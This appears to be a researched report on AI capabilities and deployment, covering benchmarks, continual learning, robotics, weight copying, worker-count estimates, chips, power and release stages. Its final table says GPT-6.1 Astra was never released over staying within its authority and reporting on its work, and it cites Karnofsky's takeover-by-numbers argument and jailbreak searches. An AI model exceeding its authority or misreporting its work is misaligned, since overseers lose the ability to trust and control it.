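The model receives each frame of ARC-AGI-3 as text, so Astra's score is little evidence of how well it handles visual input. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models three neuropsychological tests and found them weaker with visual input than with text. On the text versions, the best models matched or exceeded the human range in all three tests.

People and models differ most on the test of completing a pattern of shapes. People average 0.814 with pictures but about 0.43 when symbols replace them, whereas models do better with the symbols.

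The search for tokens hidden in boxes helps distinguish failures of memory from failures to use what is remembered. People scored 0.900 from memory and 0.981 with a written history of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full history, yet several scored near zero on the hard picture version. Even the best models were unreliable on that version. Gemini 3 Pro scored perfectly on the easy pictures but averaged 0.79 on the hard ones, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three runs.

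Models did best at card sorting. The player has to match cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning after five correct matches. Weaker models usually found the rule and then stopped applying it, or went back to one that had already failed.

Small changes in format affected models inconsistently. When models had to write out the answer to a text pattern instead of choosing from eight options, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 0.560 to 0.385, while GPT-5's rose from 0.540 to 0.605. This makes it risky to infer an underlying ability from one version of a test. The human comparison also included only 11 people at most. The models tested had a real weakness with pictures, but they all date from 2025, so the study cannot show whether Astra shares it.

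### Learning on the job

An employee who spends a day at a new firm is slightly better at the job the next morning. A deployed model's weights are exactly the same the next morning, so anything it retains has to be stored somewhere else. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes this as an update of two stores:

(θ, s) → (θ′, s′)

Here θ is the model's weights and s is everything saved outside them, such as notes and past conversations. In today's products θ′ = θ, and only s changes.

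Developers keep the weights fixed mainly because of catastrophic forgetting. A neural network spreads its knowledge over many shared weights, so adjusting them to learn something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first saw this in small networks more than 35 years ago, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and it still happens in large models. Updating a model from users' feedback would also let malicious users teach it bad behaviour. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, adds that safety tests on a model may no longer be valid once it has changed.

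Several substitutes exist. A model can take in a long record at once, up to a limit called the context window. It can search a store of documents and earlier conversations, or write notes for itself. Developers can also train a small set of extra weights for one purpose without changing the model's other weights. The longest context windows hold one or two million tokens. If a day's work came to 30,000 tokens, two million would hold about 67 working days. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing thirtyfold a year, although long records are slow and expensive to process.

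Learn2Play shows how much records of earlier attempts can improve a model's scores. Claude Opus 5's scores fell by 5.1 points between early and late attempts when it had no record of earlier ones, but rose by 11.4 points when it had complete records in its context. For Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gain was 0.3 points without records and 16.9 with them. The models' weights never changed, so the improvement came from the saved text.

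Summaries of experience were less dependable than complete records. Kimi K3 scored higher with complete records than with any method of condensing them, though Opus 5 scored higher with two of those methods. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Opus 5 failed to make a gem from one set of ingredients. The software then added a rule against many other combinations to its instructions, including one that would have worked. The original record would have let the model reconsider.

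Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, had made a similar complaint in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next. No student would learn to play, however good the instructions became. Patel had spent over 100 hours building tools for his podcast, and found that a model picked up his taste during a session and lost it afterwards. A coding assistant sometimes undid an improvement because the reason for it had dropped out of the summary of the session. He thought that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as well as a person does.

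*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds that developers would have little reason to train skills into their models one by one if they were close to a system that learned like a person. It is fair to infer from this training that the companies did not expect such a system in the near term, though they might also train these skills because customers want them now.

His critics disagree about whether the problem is easy or unimportant. Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence it was less difficult than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems with more context to become indistinguishable from human learners. *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

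Some researchers are trying to change the weights safely. Google's Titans design adds a small module that updates itself when it encounters surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning method changes some weights quickly and others slowly. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably only makes a model "forget a little bit less". Google's demonstration model had at most 1.3 billion weights, and its tests did not cover learning new skills at work.

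The *Continual Learning Exam* resembles a job more closely. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 series of five assignments, which cover 89 roles. Later assignments in a series build on earlier ones, and an agent can save what it learns but must pass each assignment to reach the next. Even with feedback and a second try at each assignment, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished 23.3 percent of the series.

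A constant pass rate would produce nearly the same figures. To finish 23.3 percent of the series, an agent needs about a 75 percent chance of passing each level, since 0.75⁵ is roughly 0.23. It would then pass about 45 percent of all levels, because each failure also forfeits the levels above. These totals are therefore no clear evidence that experience made later levels easier. However, later levels may be harder, so a constant pass rate could hide some learning, and differences in difficulty between series would complicate the calculation.

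Douglas's forecast therefore looked too optimistic by October 2026, when *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) still stated that agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments". But Patel's saxophone analogy was too pessimistic about tasks that can be put into words, because a model can read the full record of its earlier attempts and play much better on the tenth. Current systems fall further short when what they need to learn is hard to write down.

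A solution would also change the argument about deployment. Patel points out that copies of a model could pool what they learn, so one system might in effect learn every job at once.

### Physical work

Robotics has no source of training data comparable to the internet's supply of text, because few people have recorded how hands move during kitchen work. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, partly overcame this with *π0.5* (2025), a model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Most of its training examples came from other robots, other tasks and the web. With household data from about 100 places, it performed nearly as well as a version that had also been trained in the test homes. This is good evidence that the model's skills transfer to new places, but the chores were similar to those in its training data.

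Robots did badly on longer chores even when the chores were familiar. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes, entrants could train on demonstrations of all 50 tasks. The winning entry earned 26 percent of the possible credit, counting partial credit for unfinished tasks. Both results are from 2025, so they may understate what robots can do now.

A model can also do physical work indirectly, by coaching a person. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) by randomly assigning 153 novices to attempt laboratory procedures with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

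These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the full sequence. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059). The trial shows that models that answered biology questions well did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It used models from mid-2025, and no similar trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

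Physical work is the most important exception to the premise that AI systems are general, because it makes up so much of the economy. It also limits copying, since each copy of a model that controls a robot needs its own robot.

### Jagged ability

The term "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which reported an experiment with 758 consultants. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced clearly better work than those without it. On a task chosen to lie outside its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The tasks seemed about equally hard to people, so the consultants could not tell from a task's difficulty whether GPT-4 would mislead them.

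Dell'Acqua and colleagues described jaggedness as users experienced it, but measuring it across all of a model's abilities is harder. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of generality could be used for this if the difficulty scale were based on human performance, but no such scale yet covers written, visual and physical work together.

Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids part of this problem, and such comparisons show that a newer model can be worse at some tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 58.3 on the new text games, well below the 72.0 of Gemini 3.5 Flash. TNW reports that Astra had mixed results against GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by Artificial Analysis. Astra had a lower rate of false answers on a knowledge test (51 percent, down from 92) and did better on long office tasks, but it did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Its overall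 score on Artificial Analysis's index did not change, while its score on ARC-AGI-3 rose eightfold. A firm that switches to a newer model may therefore find that it does worse at a task the firm relies on.

ARC-AGI-3's designers think "jagged intelligence" is an imprecise description. In their view, current models can automate a field when their training covers its knowledge and its answers can be checked exactly, and the models fail when either condition is missing. This would make the gaps predictable. The explanation fits the training experiments on logic puzzles and the rapid progress in programming, but it does not explain why a newer Gemini plays worse than an older one.

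Specific gaps have usually closed sooner than critics expected. The Foundation's first test went unsolved for about five years. The winner of its 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles, and the 2024 record was 53.5 percent. On the third test, scores rose from almost nothing to 62.7 percent in six months. Fixed weights and a lack of physical skill have been harder to overcome, because collecting more text does little to help with either.

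### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, four academics, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, argued that language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They take AGI to mean a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, human-like workings or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

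In a summary for the University of California, Johnson writes that they sort the evidence for their case into three tiers. The first requires adequate conversation, the second requires expert performance in several fields, such as a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. They hold that leading models meet the first two, and that few people meet the third.

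One reply to the complaint that models need far more examples than children do is that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. This argument holds for skills a model already has, but less well for a job that keeps changing, because both chess masters would keep learning from their games.

The comment answers the objection that models lack bodies by arguing that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story objects in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that the definition refers to what humans can do, which includes controlling movement. The definition could exclude movement, but the comment's conclusion would then not cover the large part of paid work that requires it.

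Other critics object to judging intelligence by behaviour. Tim Maudlin argues in the same discussion that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, holds that token prediction, a known mechanism, explains what language models do, so there is no need to infer intelligence. Vannacci's standard seems too strict, since hardly any designed machine could meet it. How a model works matters to an employer mainly because it helps predict how the model will do on the next task, and a stored table would fail at the first task it had no stored answer for.

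Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, make the more practical objection that success on benchmarks is not the same as flexibility. They say that AGI originally meant robust competence in new environments, and that developers train models to do well on the tests. Some of their specific claims were soon outdated. For example, they wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but within months Astra was planning its way through games it had never seen.

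The evidence on judgement is harder to dismiss. When models and people rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave firm answers even when the material contained signs of uncertainty. A test that counted only correct verdicts would miss this difference, and someone relying on the model would have no warning that an answer was a guess.

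## From one trained model to millions of running copies

At the end of a training run, the developer has a file of numbers. To serve users in many countries, the developer has to copy that file to other data centres and load it onto enough chips to handle the requests. Copying and loading take minutes, so the number of running copies depends almost entirely on the supply of chips.

### Copying the file

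A model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second can transfer it in 80 seconds. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but LMSYS (2026), a research group that develops software for running models, works with it in a 4-bit format. In that format it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which the same link could transfer in about two minutes.

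A developer with many data centres can have each site that has the file copy it to another, instead of sending it to every site in turn. The number of sites with the file then doubles every 80 seconds, so 32 sites have the one-terabyte file in under seven minutes. Real links are shared and rarely run at full speed, but even at a tenth of the speed, this would take little more than an hour.

### Loading it onto chips

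The largest models do not fit on one chip. Most of them are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, but uses only a few for each token. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a 128-chip setup for Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, which has 384 experts and one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The operator puts different experts on different chips, and at every layer the software sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) notes that chips inside one machine exchange data much faster than chips in separate machines. The chips that hold one copy of a model therefore need to be close together, although separate copies can run on different continents.

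Moonshot has published its software for loading weights, *Checkpoint Engine*. It works in three stages, which can overlap:

1. Each machine copies a portion of the weights into the memory of its chips.
2. The chips broadcast that portion to all the others.
3. Each running model keeps the parts it needs.

Updating Kimi K2 this way took 14.4 seconds on 16 chips, which hold one full set of weights, and 16.0 seconds on 256 chips, which hold 16 sets. Moonshot reports about 20 seconds for thousands of chips. The time hardly grows because all the chips receive the data at once. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (April 2026) reported cutting the time for the same model from 53 seconds to 7.2, though the faster method uses more of the machines' main memory.

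Engineers built these tools mainly for training. In reinforcement learning, the copies of the model that attempt the problems need fresh weights at regular intervals, so a slow transfer holds up the whole run (Hao, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*). The timings apply inside one data centre, on machines that are already prepared, so they exclude the time needed to copy weights from another region or start a server from nothing.

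### Replacing a model that people are using

An operator can replace a live model by swapping the weights on all servers at once, which interrupts service for a few seconds, or by starting the new model on other chips and moving users over gradually. The gradual method needs enough spare chips to run both models for a while, but it lets the operator switch back if the new model has problems.

*Checkpoint Engine* has a separate method for adding servers while others are answering requests. The new servers copy the weights from the main memory of machines that are already running, so the existing servers can keep working. In the 256-chip test, this took 16.8 seconds for a group of up to 16 chips.

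Training works best with all the chips in one place, but Forethought points out that inference is much easier to spread across locations. A request can go to a nearby site or to whichever site has free capacity. Developers already spread inference across suppliers. OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

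A model's weights are the same everywhere, but the software that runs them has to be adapted to each type of chip. Anthropic uses three families of chips, from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so it has more of this work to do than a company that uses one. The work can be quick when engineers prepare in advance. Moonshot made K3's weights public on 26 July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), and LMSYS published its software and settings for running the model the next day. By then LMSYS had also trained a small helper model to speed up K3's output, so it had probably started work before the release.

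### How one set of weights does many jobs

One loaded set of weights serves many users at once, so a model can work on more tasks than there are loaded copies of it. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reproduces figures that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published for a full day of its service in February 2025. The service generated 168 billion tokens that day, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each request, which works out to an average of about 93,000 requests in progress at once. DeepSeek used about 1,800 chips on average, or one chip for roughly every 50 requests.

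A chip saves time by serving many requests together. For every new token, it has to read the active weights from its memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic does. If 50 users each need a token, the chip can read a weight once and use it for several of them. Larger groups of requests produce more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next one.

A chip produces far fewer tokens in total when it serves each user faster. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports 74 tokens per second per chip when every user receives 50 tokens per second. The highest output it measured on the same kind of chip was 1,376 tokens per second, or 19 times as much. On Nvidia's newer B300, output was 1,779 tokens per second per chip at the same user speed and 15,868 at its highest, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*. An operator therefore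 needs many more chips to run a million fast copies than a million slow ones.

### How many workers the training chips could supply

The chips that trained a model can also run it, so the size of the training run gives a first estimate of capacity. Let N be the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data.

1. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Generating a token therefore costs about 2N FLOP.
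2. In training, the computer also works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4N more. Training on one token costs about 6N, and the whole run costs 6ND.
3. The training computation could instead generate 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The number of active parameters, N, cancels out because a model with more of them takes proportionally more computation both to train and to run.

DeepSeek's V3 model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology, a company that supplies training data. Rounded to 15 trillion, that means the computation used for training could generate three times as many tokens, or 45 trillion. If the training run lasted 90 days, the same chips could generate 500 billion tokens a day.

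Epoch AI proposes two estimates of how many tokens make up a day's work. The first assumes that a model gets as much done per token as a person. People think at around 380 words per minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second is based on how many tokens a model needs to finish the job. GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, so eight hours of such work takes 0.8 to 8 million. The table also includes a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, the amount that The Decoder gives for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

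| Tokens per working day | Workers, if D = 15 trillion | Workers, if D = 33 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 2.1 million | 4.6 million |
| 800,000 | 625,000 | 1.4 million |
| 8 million | 62,500 | 137,500 |

These are equivalents of an eight-hour worker, and the number of running copies can be much smaller. About 116,000 copies, each handling one request at a time at 50 tokens per second, can produce 0.5 trillion tokens a day. Running day and night, each copy produces as much as 18 workers at 240,000 tokens each.

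The number of workers a developer can run depends as much on the length of the training run as on the amount of data. Training the same model in 45 days instead of 90 takes twice as many chips, which could then run twice as many workers.

### What this calculation omits

The formula 6ND covers only next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning now takes a large share of the computation in some training runs. xAI reportedly used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it built Grok 4 (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). If a developer splits computation equally like this and completes both stages within the same 90 days, it needs about twice as many chips as the formula implies and can later run about twice as many workers. If it uses the same chips for another 90 days to do the reinforcement learning, the estimate does not change.

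Chips also run less efficiently in inference than in training, because they can process all the tokens of a training passage together but have to generate a reply one token at a time. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses between 5 and 30 percent of a chip's peak speed. If a group of chips reached 40 percent of peak speed in training and 10 percent in inference, the figure of 2.1 million workers would fall to about 520,000.

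A running model has to process input as well as generate output. On the day DeepSeek reported, its service took in 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. It reused earlier results for 342 billion of the input tokens, which left 266 billion to process, or about 1.6 for every token generated. Processing input is more efficient than generating output because the model can handle input tokens in parallel, but an agent that reads long files will still complete fewer tasks than its output rate suggests.

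The largest omission from an estimate based on one training run may be the developer's other chips. The final training run uses only part of a leading company's computation, and in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computation went to experiments. Such an estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many AI workers the whole company could support.

### Why published estimates differ so much

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It started from all the chips OpenAI used for inference, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, and estimated that they could perform around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. If GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, it could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day on those chips.

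A second calculation used ChatGPT's traffic. About 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers, comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 19 trillion. At 240,000 tokens per worker per day, that equals about 80 million workers. At 0.8 million tokens it equals 24 million workers, and at 8 million tokens it equals 2.4 million. The figure of 7 million is a compromise between these estimates.

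Data from DeepSeek's service supports Epoch AI's assumption about how much computation each chip performs. Over a day, the service averaged about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, counting the tokens it wrote and the input it had to process. Epoch AI's figures imply 2.4 × 10¹⁴ per H100-equivalent. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI based its assumption partly on an estimate for a DeepSeek model.

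The number of tokens in a day's work is much less certain. The two approaches give estimates that differ more than thirtyfold, and the number also depends on the task. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thoughts would take. The estimate of 7 million workers also applies only to tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs.

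Epoch AI compares this result with an older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, OpenAI's inference chips could run about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the correct ratio is about 70. The error does not affect the 7 million estimate.

In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky calculated a much larger number, several hundred million copies running for a year each. He uses it to argue that even AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering people. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300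 million years.

The difference from the 3D calculation comes mainly from the size of the training run. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Karnofsky's run is about 110,000 times larger. But each of his copies uses about 180 times the computation that this model would need for 240,000 tokens a day, so his calculation gives about 600 times as many years of work.

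Karnofsky's assumptions come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation that human-level AI would need. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate, and that developers in 2036 have about ten times the training computation it centrally estimates for that year. If a developer succeeded with 10²⁹ FLOP and each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, his estimate would fall a hundredfold, to about 3 million copies running for a year. Karnofsky says the report's central assumptions would give a higher number than his, because they imply a later date and a larger training run. His estimate describes a future system trained with about 2,000 times the computation of Grok 4.

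Amodei's "millions of instances" falls between these estimates, but he supposes that each instance runs at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a million of them would do the work of 10 to 100 million people.

That speed depends on how many tokens a task takes. A person who thinks 240,000 tokens in eight hours averages 8 per second. LMSYS got Kimi K3 to generate about 423 per second for a single user, 50 times as fast. But if work that takes a person an hour takes a model 100,000 to 1 million tokens, a copy generating 50 tokens per second needs between 33 minutes and five and a half hours, so it could be slower than the person.

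| Estimate | Computation counted | Cost of one worker or copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D calculation | One 90-day run on 15 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens a day | 2.1 million workers |
| 3D calculation | The same | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 62,500 to 625,000 workers |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 | Both of the above | 7 million workers |
| Epoch AI, from the brain | The same | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | About 100,000 workers |
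| Amodei | A training cluster of about 2027 | Not stated | Millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Karnofsky | A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Several hundred million copies for a year |

For systems like those of 2025, an estimate of hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of running copies seems reasonable for one leading company. Estimates in the hundreds of millions mostly depend on much larger computers or a very generous view of what a token is worth.

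### Ord's objection

A better model may also need more computation for each task. Ord argues that developers increasingly improve results by using more inference, for example by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the 2.1 million workers become 21,000. Ord adds that this is equivalent to 2.1 million copies working 100 times more slowly, since the total work done each day is the same.

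Using more inference also raises the cost per task. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. With 100 times as much inference, the same work would cost $100 to $1,000. Ord therefore expects that the first systems to match people at some kinds of work might cost more than the people do. Researchers could then study these systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before the systems had large effects on the economy.

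Ord says the reasoning model could take on only 1 percent as many tasks as an equally capable model that gained its ability from pretraining. This probably overstates the loss on a fixed set of chips, because the other model would also need more computation per task. The essay's first version, published by Forethought, suggests that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 10^0.7, or 5 times, as much pretraining, so a hundredfold increase would be worth about 25 times as much. If a developer got there by making both the model and its training data five times larger, every token would take five times as much computation to generate. A task would then take 100 times as much computation with the extra reasoning and 5 times as much with the larger model, so the reasoning model could handle about 5 percent as many tasks as the larger one.

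But the developer would have needed 25 times as many chips to train the larger model in the same time, and could then use all of them to run it. A company that relied on longer reasoning instead would have about 1/500 as many copies on the first day.

Two things could reduce the effect. A user can save long reasoning for hard problems, so the average task need not cost 100 times more. A developer can also use expensive inference during training and teach the results to a cheaper model, paying once for an improvement that every copy shares. Ord points to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which repeatedly trained its Go network to predict the moves it had found through a slow search. DeepSeek used a related method for V4, training separate expert models in different subjects and then combining their skills in one model.

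### Had pretraining stalled?

Ord's argument began with a possible slowdown in pretraining. The February 2025 version cited reports from unnamed employees that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, and it explored a future in which pretrained models stayed at GPT-4's level or improved only slowly. The October version changed that level to GPT-5's and said that growth in pretraining seemed to have slowed, by an unclear amount.

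The strong form of the claim was wrong about scale. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to pretraining, as the reports about xAI imply, that stage used roughly 12 times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that analysts usually estimate for GPT-4. This comparison doesn't show whether the extra computation was worth its cost, and Ord doubts that Grok 4's equally large reinforcement learning stage improved it much.

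Ord suggested that developers were running out of good text. DeepSeek more than doubled its training data between V3 and V4, while active parameters rose from 37 to 49 billion. By the 6ND formula, its pretraining computation nearly tripled, from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A shortage of text therefore did not stop DeepSeek, but even the larger figure is below GPT-4's, so it is weak evidence about the limits that the largest developers face. Moonshot's active parameters rose from 32 billion in K2 to 104 billion in K3 within about a year. The leading American companies publish too little to settle the question for their newest models.

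The objection holds even if pretraining has not stopped, because it depends only on the computation per task rising, and the most impressive results of 2026 were expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost about $342 per game, and each of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at an OSWorld task cost about as much as a person's wages for the same work. K3 also activates nearly three times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's R1, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike R1, was not sold at a discount to its rivals.

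Better hardware, by contrast, lowers the cost of inference. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of running R1 at 50 tokens per second per user at $4.38 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.35 on a B300. An operator with the newer chip could afford about 12 times as much inference for the same money. One new generation of chips would still fall far short of offsetting a hundredfold increase in inference.

### The supply of chips

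Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier and 103,000 at the end of 2023. OpenAI split its 2025 computation roughly evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Half of the year-end total is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, 1.8 times the number used in the estimate of 7 million workers. If nothing else had changed, that estimate would now be about 13 million.

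| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

When a company finishes training a model, it usually wants to keep the training half of its chips for the next model rather than switch them to running the new one. The other half is already running the previous model, so the new model gets most of its capacity by displacing an older one. If the new model needs three times as much computation per task, the company can serve a third as many tasks with it until more chips arrive.

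New chips arrive much more slowly than new weights. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that around 16 million of these were operating, assuming installation takes three months. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported a gap of about three months between delivery and first revenue, which it later cut to weeks.

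The five developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the operating total. The rest ran recommendation systems, open models, image generators and much else. In principle, a leading developer can rent more of this remaining capacity and expand faster than the industry builds new capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic have been doing this, and their demand started to strain the market in 2026. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, although each new generation of chips does the same work for less money. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

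The shortage also affected customers. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek's rivals were raising prices and capping usage as customers adopted agents, which use many more tokens than a conversation does. The usage caps are a direct sign that chips were limiting deployment, because another copy of the weights would have cost the developer almost nothing.

### Power

OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure is enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Computing capacity grew faster than power because newer chips are more efficient. The power needed for computing capacity equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1 over those two years.

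The 480,000 H100-equivalents behind Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers draw 1.1 kilowatts each, which comes to about half a gigawatt in total, or 75 watts per worker. A hundred times as many workers would need about 50 gigawatts with the same chips and models. OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Limited power would therefore prevent one company from running hundreds of millions of workers for some years, unless each worker came to need much less computation.

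Inference can use power wherever it is available. A developer that cannot get a gigawatt at one site can run copies at ten sites with a tenth of a gigawatt each, while a large training run is much harder to divide. Ord makes this point about scaling inference in general. Splitting inference across sites removes one obstacle to worldwide deployment, but it does not increase the total supply of electricity.

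AI companies can grow only temporarily by renting a larger share of existing chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and quadrupled their capacity every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry could build new capacity. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of American GDP, and Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require this spending to more than double every year. It considers that feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

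## Who is allowed to use a new model, and when

Even with enough chips and power, a new model reaches the public only when its developer, and sometimes a government, allows it. A finished model passes through up to six stages of access:

1. Internal testing: staff measure what the model can do and try to make it misbehave.
2. Selected partners: a few organisations, often ones that work on cybersecurity, use it under special terms.
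3. Paying users: subscribers use it in the developer's apps, and programmers connect their own software to it through an API (application programming interface) and pay by the token.
4. Cloud platforms: Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer it to their own business customers.
5. Free users: anyone with an account can use it, usually within tight limits.
6. Downloadable weights: the developer publishes the file, and anyone with suitable chips can run it.

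Developers skip stages or change their order, and the leading American companies rarely take their strongest models to the sixth.

Even a developer's own staff may now have to wait until a new model passes testing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), staff could not use GPT-6 Astra until it had passed an evaluation of its alignment, roughly whether it respects its instructions and limits. Developers also search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports automated searching equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100, an older chip. Ten thousand of those chips could do that in about three days, but the work took several weeks, probably because engineers had to fix the weaknesses they found and then test again.

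### Release dates from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

In this table, general access means that any paying customer in a supported country can use the model.

| Model | Announced | Days to general access | Stated reason for the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Never released generally | Ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 0, then suspended for 19 days | Export controls after a report of a jailbreak |
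| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 13 | Request from the American government |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | About 2 | Critical level of cyber capability |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 | Further testing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | Never released | Staying within its authority, and reporting on its work |
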